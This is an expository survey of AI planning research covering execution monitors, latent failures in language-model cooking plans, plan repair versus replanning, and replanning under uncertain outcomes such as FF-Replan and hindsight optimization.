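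Fritz and McIlraith tested a monitor that checks whether a plan is still optimal. They used nine shopping problems and changed one fact at a time, which gave 2,574 cases. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases, and the plan had become invalid in 105. The monitor triggered replanning in the remaining 684, although the old plan was still optimal in 340 of them. These false alarms occur because the monitor has only a lower bound on the cost of an unfinished alternative. Checking was on average 209 times faster than planning from scratch, and it was slower in only 8 cases.

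### When the monitor relies on a faulty model

All these conditions come from the action model. Fikes wrote in 1971 that if a kernel is true, the rest of the plan will work, provided that the actions have the effects described. In his example with the boxes, the map is wrong but the action descriptions are right, whereas with a learned model the action descriptions may be wrong too.

The learned Pickup(B) from the earlier example lacks the precondition "truck at B". Regression through the faulty plan Pickup(B), Move(A, C), Unload(C) therefore gives the condition "truck at A" and "package at B". Both facts are true at the start, so the monitor approves a pickup that cannot work. The failed attempt changes nothing, so the condition still holds, and a monitor like PLANEX will keep approving the same pickup without ever calling the planner.

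An agent cannot detect a false effect until it has taken the action. If the model wrongly lists "package at C" as an effect of Move(B, C), the agent leaves the package at B and discovers the mistake only at C. Detection may take even longer if the agent cannot observe the expected effect directly. For example, an agent that wrongly expects an action to fill a closed crate will find out only when it opens the crate.

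Regression reveals some model errors early. Suppose the model fails to delete "truck at A" when the truck drives away, and the goal also requires the truck at A. A precondition check does not detect the error. Regression detects it after the first move, when the truck is at B, because it carries "truck at A" back through the plan as a condition that must stay true.

Unnecessary preconditions cause false alarms. The monitor stops the agent when one of them becomes false, even though the plan would have worked. With a safe action model, whose plans are all sound, false alarms are the only mistakes the monitor can make, as long as the assumptions behind the model hold.

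### Monitors learned from images

Another option is to train the monitor directly on recordings of successful and failed actions. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) trains a neural network that takes a camera image and a description of an action, such as "pour juice into cup", and classifies the image as showing the action's preconditions, its effects or neither. People don't have to list the relevant facts, but they do have to label the recordings and mark the periods before, during and after each action. The training also encourages the network to represent the change from "before" to "after" in a way that matches the action's description.

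Sliwowski and Lee recorded 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations in which a human-controlled robot arm picked up, poured, placed and wiped things. On the 30 percent of recordings kept out of training, the network was 97 percent accurate at detecting anomalies, compared with 86 percent for the best other method. On an older set of 235 recordings of a different robot, the figures were 89 and 82 percent. The network takes about 21 milliseconds to evaluate six actions, so it can check every camera image.

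On the real robot, the network produced some false alarms, so the system reports a problem only after detecting an anomaly in eight consecutive images. It also suspends checking during the main part of an action, because a half-finished pour may look like neither "before" nor "after". In one trial, a person pulled the robot while it was pouring and caused a spill. The network's output switched to "neither" at once, but the system reported the problem only when the pour was supposed to be over.

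The network also works poorly on types of robots it was not trained on, and it checks one action at a time, not the rest of the plan. In the delivery example, a monitor like this would still let the truck leave for B after the package had gone.

FAVOR, a system from October 2026, compares what happens with a much more detailed prediction. It works with world action models, which are robot controllers that first generate a short video of how the task should proceed and then work out the movements that would produce it. FAVOR keeps the generated images and compares one with the camera's view after every fourth action (Qin, Tan and Wang, *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*).

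Some differences between the generated images and reality are harmless, so Qin and colleagues trained a second network to recognize the ones that matter. They first trained it on pairs of simulated runs that started from the same state, one with disturbed movements and one without, so they could label the point where the two diverged. They then continued training it on complete runs labeled only as successes or failures.

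FAVOR compares its detector with five others on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each detector's threshold was set so that it would raise an alarm in 5 percent of a separate set of successful runs. FAVOR's detector flagged 97.1 percent of the failed runs, and the best alternatives flagged 73.5 percent. It also scored the failed run higher in 99.2 percent of all possible pairs of one failed and one successful run (an AUROC of 0.992). The sample may have been small, since all six detection rates match whole numbers out of 34 failures.

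Because failures are rare in these tasks, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Without monitoring, the controller fails in 2.15 percent of runs. In 1,000 runs, a detector with these error rates would give about 21 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

An alarm may also come too late. The 97.1 percent counts every failed run that had an alarm at any point, and Qin and colleagues note that the score may rise only after the error has become irreversible. With the system's recovery method switched on, failures fell from 86 to 76 in 4,000 runs.

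FAVOR also depends on the controller's own prediction. If the generated video shows the robot lifting the wrong mug, and the robot then lifts it, the predicted and actual images match. The second network may still recognize the mistake from its training on failed runs, but comparing the images won't reveal it.

### Failures that raise no error

Some plans go wrong even though the agent can carry out every action. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how often language models write such plans for cooking. They call a failure immediate if the agent cannot carry out an action because its preconditions don't hold. A latent failure violates no precondition and produces no error at the time, but spoils the result or creates a hazard.

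Some latent failures are also irreversible. A cook who forgot to salt the soup can add the salt later. But if the cook slices raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, nothing done afterward will make the vegetables safe to eat raw.

SIMMER is a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 types of objects, which Lu and colleagues compiled from online recipes with the help of a language model and then corrected by hand. A program executes each plan step by step and records violated preconditions. It also tracks changes that the agent would not notice, such as contamination spreading from raw meat to a cutting board and then to other food. At the end, it checks for contaminated or uncooked food and for appliances that are still on.

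In March 2026, Lu and colleagues had six language models write plans for 100 recipes, with an average of about 27 actions per recipe. The table gives the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind:

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
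| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |

The most common latent failure was the spread of contamination by contact. The models also left out steps that recipes leave unstated, such as washing dirty eggs before cracking them, and did not switch off the oven once the dish was ready. The program continues after an immediate failure, so some of the latent failures occurred in plans that would have stopped earlier in a real kitchen.

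Feedback during execution nearly eliminated immediate failures but increased latent ones. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the whole plan in advance, its plans averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures. With ReAct, a method in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98, and the share of plans without any failure fell from 13 to 10 percent. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback doesn't reveal latent failures, and the extra actions taken during replanning create more opportunities for them.

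The model did better when asked to predict the result of each action and check it for hazards before including it in the plan. Latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan, and 54 percent of the plans had no failures. But the instructions mention some of the hazards that SIMMER tests for, including the shared cutting board. GPT-5.4 also ran with a high reasoning setting in this test and a low one in the original, which may account for part of the improvement. When Lu and colleagues kept the instructions for tracking the state but removed the safety checks, latent failures stayed at 1.13 per plan.

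Goal regression could catch the chicken problem if the action model described how contamination spreads and the goal required clean vegetables. Slicing the vegetables would then require that the board be clean. Slicing chicken on the board deletes that fact, so no starting state would satisfy the condition for the whole plan, and the check would reject the plan before the agent began. SIMMER can detect the failure because people wrote contamination into its model of the kitchen. An agent that learns its model from logs with no facts about contamination would have no contamination condition to monitor.

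## Repairing the old plan or making a new one

When a monitor finds that the rest of the plan will not work, the agent can replan from the current state or repair the old plan. Even after a small change, the two can give quite different results.

Suppose the truck is at A with two packages on board, package 1 for B and package 2 for C, and every drive requires an open road. Before the truck leaves, the agent learns that the road between A and B has closed. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will now send the truck to C first. A repair that replaces only the blocked drive will send it to B by way of C:

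| Plan | Actions |
|---|---|
| Old | Move(A, B), Unload(1, B), Move(B, C), Unload(2, C) |
| New | Move(A, C), Unload(2, C), Move(C, B), Unload(1, B) |
| Repaired | Move(A, C), Move(C, B), Unload(1, B), Move(B, C), Unload(2, C) |

The repaired plan is longer because the truck passes through C without delivering the package it is carrying for C, and has to come back. But it keeps three of the four old actions, and B still gets its package first. This matters if someone has arranged their day around the old plan. *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt) mentions bookings and commitments to other agents, and users who may accept a familiar plan more readily than an entirely different one.

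### Removing actions and filling the gap

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt treat repair as two operations: removing actions that stand in the way and adding actions that lead to the goal. An ordinary planner can already do the adding. Their method also uses the planner's heuristic, a quick estimate of how much work remains, to decide what to remove. For the truck it works like this:

1. The program links two actions if one supplies a fact that the other needs. Move(A, B) supplies "truck at B" to Unload(1, B) and Move(B, C), and Move(B, C) supplies "truck at C" to Unload(2, C).
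2. It picks candidates for removal. Trying every combination would take too long, so it starts at the edges of the plan, with actions that rely on the starting state, achieve a goal or have an effect that nothing later uses. All four actions qualify here, because each drive needs an open road and each unloading needs a package that is already on board.
3. It removes each candidate in turn and estimates the work needed to complete what is left. Without Move(A, B), the truck only has to find another way to B. If the program removes any other action instead, Move(A, B) stays in the plan, and no added action can reopen the road.
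4. The planner completes the most promising candidate. Here it adds Move(A, C) and Move(C, B).
5. If the planner cannot complete any candidate, the program removes more. Each candidate now includes the actions directly linked to it, and candidates that overlap merge into one. In a plan this short, the second round would already remove everything, and the repair would become ordinary replanning.

Some plans can be repaired by adding steps without removing any. A driver who finds a flat tire before a meeting may only need to add the steps for changing it. If that would take too long, the driver has to remove the drive from the plan and take a taxi instead.

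Van der Krogt and de Weerdt added this method to a planner called VHPOP and tested it on more than 250 problems from three domains, each with a few changes to the starting state or the goals. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases. On some problems with a ball-carrying robot, VHPOP found no plan from scratch within 200 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. But on one logistics problem, the planner backtracked 228 times when repairing and only 45 times when planning from scratch, because the heuristic led it in the wrong direction from the partial plan it was given.

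### Why small damage does not guarantee an easy repair

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared the worst-case difficulty of modifying an existing plan with that of generating a new one. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Nebel and Koehler proved that modifying an existing plan is also PSPACE-complete.

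Modifying a plan has been proved to be as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case, even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. If a program could always adapt a plan quickly to one additional goal fact, it could solve any planning problem quickly. It would start with an empty goal, which the empty plan achieves, and add the facts of the real goal one at a time. At least some of these steps must therefore be as hard as planning itself.

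Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the task even harder. Nebel and Koehler showed that some restricted kinds of planning problems can be solved in polynomial time, but deciding whether a solution can keep a given number of the old steps is NP-complete. This kind of repair is harder because it has to find a plan that contains a large part of the old one, while planning from scratch can use any plan that works. There is also no efficient general way to work out the largest reusable part beforehand.

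The best-known experiments, however, favor repair. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared replanning with a repair method they built on the planner LPG. The repaired plans were closer to the originals, and the program found them more efficiently. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, quotes their figures for DriverLog-Time, a domain in which drivers deliver packages by truck and actions take time. Repair changed 8.9 percent of the actions in the first step of the plan, compared with 66 percent for replanning. Repair's advantage also grew with the size of the problem.

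The theorems concern the hardest cases and the experiments concern a sample of benchmark problems, so the two results are compatible. After a modest change, much of the old plan usually still works and gives the search a good place to start. The theorems mean only that small damage to a plan doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Nebel and Koehler themselves say that reuse may save time in some situations.

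They also point out that practical systems for reusing plans keep whatever seems to help the search and drop the rest, rather than keeping as much of the old plan as possible. They think maximal reuse is worth requiring only if abandoning planned steps causes problems of its own. In that case the agent does extra computation to protect its commitments, not to save time.

### Finding the closest plan

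Fox and colleagues called the similarity between the old plan and its replacement plan stability. The usual measure is a distance that counts the actions removed and the actions added:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Here π is the old plan and π′ is the new one. An action that occurs twice counts twice. The repaired truck plan drops one action and adds two, so its distance from the old plan is 3. The plan made from scratch drops two drives and adds two others, so its distance is 4.

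In *Plan proximity*, Patrón and Birch criticize this measure for ignoring the order and outcomes of actions. Two plans with the same actions in a different order have a distance of zero, even if the new order moves a customer's delivery from first to last.

Most repair methods tend to produce a similar plan but don't guarantee the most similar one. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, presented the first method that does. They translate the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs, so that any planner that minimizes cost can solve it:

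- Using an action from the old plan is free, up to the number of times the old plan contained it.
- Any other action costs 1, including further repetitions of an old one.
- When the new plan is finished, the planner takes a special "switch" action. After that, it can only pay 1 for each old action that it left out.

The translated goal requires the planner to either use each old action or incur a cost for dropping it. The total cost therefore equals the distance between the plans, and the solution with the lowest cost is the plan closest to the old one. In the truck example, the new drives add 2 to the cost and dropping Move(A, B) adds 1. No plan can have a lower cost, because the truck cannot use the closed road and needs two new drives to reach B. The size of the translated problem grows only linearly with the size of the original problem and plan.

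Finding an optimal solution can still take a long time. In a longer article on the method, Saetti and Scala used problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and changed each starting state by applying one, two or five random actions. They gave each planner 30 minutes to find either an optimal new plan or the closest repair. A* without a heuristic, a simple search method, solved 181 of the 318 problems by replanning and 193 by repair. Delfi1, which won the competition's track for optimal planners, solved 243 by replanning and 222 by repair.

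The results varied widely between domains. In Data-Net, Delfi1 solved 39 of 48 problems by replanning and all 48 by repair, but in Agricola it solved 39 by replanning and only 13 by repair. The results also depended on the size of the disturbance. With the simple search, repair led 75 to 60 after one random action but trailed 53 to 59 after five. Saetti and Scala suspect that trying to reuse old actions becomes a hindrance as fewer of them remain relevant.

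In return, repair gives the agent a plan much closer to the old one. On the Agricola problems that Delfi1 solved both ways, the average distance from the old plan was 28.5 with replanning and 5.2 with repair. In Termes, the averages were 28.9 and 0.7.

An agent that can accept a plan fairly close to the old one can use a faster planner such as LAMA, which does not have to prove that its first plan is the best. With LAMA, replanning solved 247 problems and repair solved 250. Repair still produced plans closer to the old ones in every domain except Termes, where the old plans were very long and seemed to give the search no useful guidance.

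### Repairing hierarchical plans

Many practical planners work from tasks instead of goals alone. In a hierarchical task network (HTN), a designer supplies methods that break a large task into smaller ones until only actions remain. The task "Get the package to C" might have one method for delivery by road and another for delivery by boat. After a failure, a repair program can choose another method for the affected task without changing the other tasks.

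*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three plan-repair programs and finds that they solve different problems. Suppose the agent is halfway through a delivery by road when the road closes. Two of the programs, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, may start a boat delivery from wherever the package now is. The third, which the paper calls Rewrite, requires everything the agent has done and will do to fit the methods. No method combines half a road delivery with a whole boat delivery, so Rewrite rejects this repair. If it finds no other, it reports the problem as unsolvable.

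SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER also differ from each other in which preconditions they check. Suppose the boat method is only for insured packages, but none of its actions depends on insurance. If the insurance lapses before that part of the plan begins, SHOPFixer treats the plan as broken. IPyHOPPER checks only the actions' preconditions, so it continues with the plan. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can find every repair SHOPFixer can, and that IPyHOPPER and Rewrite can each find repairs that neither of the other two can.

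A count of solved problems is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what counted as a repair. Rewrite's strict definition would suit an agent whose methods encode a safety procedure that the whole record of its actions must follow. But it would rule out good solutions for a delivery company that only wants the package to arrive.

Zaidins and colleagues also compared speed on three competition domains, Openstacks, Rovers and Satellites. Rewrite was often the slowest because it derives so much of the plan again. IPyHOPPER simulates the rest of the plan and backtracks one decision at a time. This adds little overhead, so it could be the fastest on small problems. SHOPFixer tracks which actions depend on which, so it can return directly to the decision that caused the trouble, which saved time on larger problems.

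The speed comparison is less fair than the theorems. Some of the researchers had developed SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, but the team had to write its own version of Rewrite because no working program was available. It also found only one planner that could handle the translated problems.

### Replanning, repairing or editing a trip

In September 2026, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit*, tested IPyHOPPER on a more familiar task. A traveler has accepted an itinerary, and then a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways to revise the trip:

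- To replan, a language model extracts the traveler's requirements, and the constraint solver Z3 then builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
- To repair, IPyHOPPER reconstructs the task hierarchy behind the itinerary and replaces the affected part, without using a language model.
- To edit, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items. This method is an adaptation of a system called iTIMO.

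The main test had 500 cases with one disruption each. In 375 of them a valid revision existed. In the other 125 a required hotel was unavailable, and the correct answer was that the trip could not go ahead as requested. The last two columns cover only successful revisions:

| Method | Valid revisions found (%) | Impossible cases recognized (%) | Overall success (%) | Average changes | Old items kept (%) |
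|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0 | 100 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1 | 68 | 84.6 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5 | 98 | 91.0 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Repair, IPyHOPPER | 95.7 | 100 | 96.8 | 1.0 | 93 |
| Editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.7 | 100 | 87.8 | 1.0 | 93 |
| Editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.8 | 100 | 88.6 | 1.0 | 92 |
| Editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.3 | 48 | 67.0 | 1.0 | 92 |

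Replanning with Gemini and repair with IPyHOPPER were practically tied, at 485 and 484 successes. But on the 346 cases that both revised successfully, replanning made 6.8 changes to the trip on average, while repair made exactly one. In another 200 cases, where Yuan and colleagues disrupted two or three things at once, replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate.

The replanning solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, and a version that penalized changes might have disturbed far fewer than six or seven items. IPyHOPPER's list of possible replacements targeted the disrupted items, which helped it find the damage.

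All the disruptions also came before the traveler had left, so the benchmark tests how well a program revises a plan that hasn't started. It doesn't cover a traveler who is already stranded in the wrong city and no longer has some of the original options.

### When repair is worth it: a mathematical model

Tewari, who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, proposed a model of this choice in November 2026. It weighs the cost of computing a plan against the plan's quality and the trouble that changes cause for other people. The model uses these quantities:

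- *n* is the number of actions left in the plan, and *d* is the share of them that the disruption affects, from 0 to 1.
- *V* is the value of the best plan still available.
- c_R(*d*) is the cost of computing a repair, and c_P the cost of replanning.
- Δ(*d*) is the value lost because a repaired plan may be worse than the best one.
- δ_R(*d*) and δ_P measure how much repair and replanning change the plan, per action.
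- σ is the price of each change, for example the cost of telling a customer about a new delivery time.

The two options are then worth

repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − c_R(*d*) − σ*n*δ_R(*d*)

replanning: *V* − c_P − σ*n*δ_P

and repair is better when the difference between them is positive:

c_P − c_R(*d*) − Δ(*d*) + σ*n*(δ_P − δ_R(*d*)) > 0

Tewari assumes that the effort of a repair, its loss of quality and its number of changes all start at zero and rise steadily with the damage. Repair never changes the plan more than replanning does. If the damage is total, repair takes at least as much effort as replanning once the loss of quality is included.

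With no damage, the difference is c_P + σ*n*δ_P, which is positive. It falls as *d* rises, so it can reach zero only once. The agent should repair below that point and replan above it. If σ is high enough, the difference never reaches zero, and repair is better however deep the damage is. A third option, giving up or asking a human, is best when neither plan is worthwhile.

For a plan with 20 remaining actions and the invented values c_P = 6, c_R(*d*) = 8*d*, Δ(*d*) = 4*d*, δ_P = 0.8 and δ_R(*d*) = 0.4*d*, the difference is 6 + 16σ − (12 + 8σ)*d*. If changes carry no penalty (σ = 0), the agent should repair as long as the disruption affects less than half the plan. The threshold rises to about 71 percent when σ = 0.25, and when σ is 0.75 or more, repair is always at least as good as making a new plan.

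With fast language models, replanning may take almost no effort. If c_P is close to 0, the threshold is also about 0 when σ = 0, but about 29 percent when σ = 0.25. In this model, when making a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep a damaged one is the penalty for changing it.

The structure of the plan also matters, because one broken action can affect every action that depends on it. If a plan has *n* actions and R pairs in which one action depends on another, directly or indirectly, a randomly chosen broken action affects 1 + R/*n* actions on average, counting itself. This average is 10.5 for a sequence of 20 actions that each depend on the one before, and 3 for four independent chains of five actions. An agent with the four-chain plan can therefore lose more actions before it should replan.

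This count is an upper limit. The other three actions in the truck plan all depend on Move(A, B), directly or indirectly, so by this measure the closed road affects the whole plan. But the detour through C also gets the truck to B, and those three actions then work as before. An agent that only followed the dependencies would overestimate the damage and might replan unnecessarily.

Tewari checked the propositions numerically and found no violations, which supports the algebra but not the assumptions. The doubtful assumption is that repair gets steadily harder as damage increases. Under Nebel and Koehler's theorems, a tiny change can require an arbitrarily difficult repair, and in Saetti and Scala's tests the difficulty depended heavily on the domain. To use the threshold, a designer would first have to measure this difficulty for the agent in question.

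### Both responses trust the model

In all these experiments, the planning program received a changed state, a changed goal or an updated list of available resources. None tested what happens when the action descriptions are wrong.

Suppose the road from A to B is open but passes under a bridge too low for the truck, and the model doesn't include height. As with the faulty Pickup(B), the failed attempt changes nothing, so the old plan still looks valid. Saetti and Scala's method would return it as the closest plan, at a distance of zero. A planner that starts afresh might choose the equally short route through C, or it might choose the road under the bridge again.

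The planner FF-Replan relies on trying again when outcomes are random. If a plan fails because the learned model is wrong, trying again does not help until the agent corrects the model.

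## Treating uncertain outcomes as certain and replanning

FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. It ignored the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which most of its rivals used in their calculations. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) found the success of such a simple program quite surprising.

In this kind of problem, the planner receives a list of possible outcomes for each action, with the probability of each. A full solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the agent might reach. Computing one can take very long, because surprises can lead to so many different states. FF-Replan computes only one sequence of actions at a time:

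1. It replaces every uncertain action with one or more actions whose outcomes are certain. This step is called determinization, and the program does it once, at the start.
2. FF, a fast planner for actions with certain outcomes, finds a plan from the current state.
3. The agent follows the plan until it reaches a state that the plan did not predict.
4. FF makes a new plan from that state. The agent continues in this way until it reaches the goal.

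### One action, two determinizations

Suppose Pickup(B) puts the package in the truck 80 percent of the time. Otherwise the gripper slips and nothing changes. Single-outcome determinization keeps one outcome, such as the most likely one. All-outcomes determinization turns each outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose whichever outcome helps reach the goal. The agent carries out the real Pickup(B) whichever version appears in the plan.

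| Chance that the pickup works | Single-outcome (most likely) | All-outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | One pickup, which always works | Two pickups, one that always works and one that always slips |
| 20% | One pickup, which always slips, so FF finds no plan | The same two pickups |

With all outcomes available, the planner chooses an action only if some sequence of possible outcomes leads from that action to the goal, so the agent stops when it is in a dead end. But the planner treats an outcome that occurs once in a thousand attempts like one that occurs every time, so it does nothing to avoid a dead end that it could still escape by luck.

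In a domain without dead ends, treating uncertain outcomes as certain only delays the agent. A plan with four uncertain actions that each go as planned 80 percent of the time works about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). When an action doesn't go as planned, the agent makes a new plan and tries again.

### FF-Replan in the competitions

In the competition, a server sent each planner the current state, received an action, drew the outcome at random and sent back the new state. Each planner had up to 30 trials per problem, and in 2004 it had 15 minutes for all 30. The organizers recorded how many trials reached the goal and the average number of actions in those trials.

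The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. It succeeded in every trial of the nine blocksworld problems, in which a gripper stacks blocks and may drop one on the table. The winning version failed completely in two of them, apparently because FF took too long. Yoon and colleagues think the all-outcomes version was faster because it could use failures as shortcuts. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but a failed pickup puts it there in one.

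Both versions also succeeded in every trial of five delivery problems, where a truck occasionally drives to the wrong city. The results for the other six problems were more mixed:

| Problem | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires, with roadside help | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Air travel (ztravel) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Filing | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0 | 11 | 17 |
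| Tires, without roadside help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |

In the air travel problem, each action needs a completing step that rarely works, so the agent has to repeat it. The most likely outcome of that step is that nothing happens, so FF finds no plan when it is given only that outcome.

The two tire problems show how much a dead end matters. In both, one route has spare tires along the way and the other has none. In the problem where the driver can call for help, a flat tire only causes a delay, and FF-Replan always reaches the destination. In the other problem, a flat tire on the route without spares is a dead end. FF-Replan does not favor the route with spares, because neither determinization makes it plan for a flat tire.

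In the exploding-block problem, putting down a block may set off an explosion that destroys the table or a block the agent needs. The best strategy is to detonate each block first by putting it down on blocks that the goal does not require. No other entrant succeeded even once, including the planners that used the probabilities.

FF-Replan was not an official entrant in the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on that year's 135 problems, 15 from each of nine domains. It had a higher success rate than the official winner, FPG, in every domain except a scheduling one, where FPG led 54 to 51 percent. But FF-Replan's solutions could be very long. In a ball-catching domain, it succeeded in 54 percent of trials and FPG in 23 percent, but its successful trials took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for FPG. Some of that difference may come from FF-Replan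 solving harder problems.

Yoon and colleagues attributed the results to benchmarks that mostly failed to test the full difficulty of planning with uncertain outcomes, rather than to probabilities being unimportant. The exploding-block problems of 2006 were much easier than the one in 2004. Many of the tire problems required no careful choice of route, and in others FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky. They suggested that future organizers use a replanner while designing problems, to make sure it does badly on some of them.

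### When the probabilities matter

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems would expose the weakness. They called a problem probabilistically interesting if determinizing it loses crucial information. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes their conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
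- Where the paths divide, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes.
- The agent can reduce the risk of a dead end by choosing a different action, and both the safer action and the riskier one might still lead to the goal.

Blocksworld fails the last condition because dropping a block never makes the goal unreachable. A problem also fails it if every path carries the same risk, or if the risky action could never have led to the goal.

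Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Calling is obviously better, but two of the three determinizations that Little and Thiebaux considered lead to the wrong choice:

| Determinization | Cost of climbing without the ladder | Cost of calling, then using the ladder | Choice |
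|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All outcomes, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All outcomes, each costs −ln(its probability) | 0.51 | 0 | Call |

The first determinization removes the fall. The second includes it, but the planner picks the outcome in which the climb is safe. Replanning can't correct either mistake, because no plan can reach the goal after a fatal fall.

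With the logarithm in the last row, the planner chooses the most probable plan, since adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. This gives the right answer for the climber, but the planner still evaluates one sequence of events at a time. Suppose a call brings either a neighbor with a ladder or the fire department with a lift, each with a probability of 50 percent, and the person has to do something different in each case. Calling is still perfectly safe, but the planner chooses the climb because a safe climb has a probability of 0.6 and each rescue has a probability of only 0.5.

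### Planning in sampled futures

Hindsight optimization brings the probabilities back by drawing them in advance. A sampled future fixes how each action would turn out at each step, as if someone had rolled all the dice beforehand. Within one future nothing is uncertain, so FF can plan in it. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, describe the basic method:

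1. Draw a number of futures according to the real probabilities.
2. For each action available now, and each state it could lead to, find a plan in every future.
3. Average the costs of these plans, weighted by the probability of each resulting state.
4. Take the action with the lowest average and repeat the process in the next state.

For the climber, the method finds that calling gets them to the ground in every future and that climbing alone fails 40 percent of the time. It also handles the choice between the neighbor and the fire department, because it adds up both rescues.

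The method is still too optimistic in one respect. Let *C*(*s*, *F*, π) be the cost of following policy π from state *s* in future *F*. The real value of a state and the value that hindsight optimization estimates are

*V*\*(*s*) = min over π of E[*C*(*s*, *F*, π)]

*V*ʰⁱⁿᵈ(*s*) = E[min over π of *C*(*s*, *F*, π)]

where E is the average over futures. A real agent must choose one policy for all futures, but the estimate uses the best policy for each future separately. It can therefore never be higher than the real cost, and it is often lower.

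Suppose two roads lead to C, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of trapping the truck. Taking either road now succeeds half the time. If the truck waits one step, it still has both roads, and at least one of them is safe in three quarters of the sampled futures. The planner uses a safe road in each of those futures, so it estimates that waiting has a 75 percent chance of success. If the penalty for waiting is small, the truck may wait forever.

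Hindsight optimization also takes a lot of computation. With 20 actions and 30 futures, it needs at least 600 plans for a single decision. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues reduced this by first making one plan per future from the current state, then evaluating only the actions that begin one of those plans. If two actions qualify, about 90 plans are enough. Their planner also reuses a sequence of actions when the plans for all the futures share it, and it adds one all-outcomes plan in case the goal depends on an unlikely outcome, as in the air travel problem.

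The shortcut can exclude the best action. If the climber had ten risky ways down, each shorter than calling for help and each with a 50 percent chance of success, at least one would work in all but one of 1,024 futures. The plan would start with calling for help only in that one future. Even so, the improved planner was competitive with each earlier competition's winner on that competition's problems.

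### Preparing for surprises in advance

RFF, which won the competition in 2008, starts with a determinized plan. It then picks states that the agent might reach but for which the policy has no action yet, plans from them in advance in the same way as FF-Replan, and adds these plans to the policy. It stops when the probability of reaching a state without an action falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose a delivery includes three drives, and each has a 10 percent chance of taking the truck to the wrong place. The probability of having to replan is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). If RFF adds a plan for when the first drive goes wrong, and this plan has no uncertain actions, the probability falls to about 17 percent. RFF can then stop adding plans if the threshold is 20 percent.

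The threshold limits how often the agent needs a new plan, but it doesn't ensure that the agent takes the safest way to the goal. If the climber's first plan is to climb down alone, RFF can't add a plan for the fatal fall, because none exists. Schmalz (2022), in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, notes that neither FF-Replan nor RFF guarantees the highest possible chance of reaching the goal or the lowest expected cost.

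Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, proposed a range of simplifications between determinization and the full problem. For each action, they divide the outcomes into primary outcomes, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, which it considers at most *k* times in any sequence of events. The planner adds a counter *j* to each state, starting at *k*:

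- While *j* is above zero, every outcome keeps its real probability, and each exception lowers *j* by one.
- When *j* reaches zero, the planner considers only primary outcomes and scales up their probabilities so that they add up to 1.

This is single-outcome determinization when each action has one primary outcome and *k* = 0. In the climber example, *k* = 1 is enough for the planner to choose to call for help, because it must now consider one exception, the fall, with its real probability of 40 percent.

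Planning for at most *k* exceptions, meaning outcomes other than the expected one, can save a lot of work. A sequence of 20 actions with two possible outcomes each can turn out in 1,048,576 ways, but only 21 of these have at most one exception. If more than *k* exceptions occur during execution, the agent replans.

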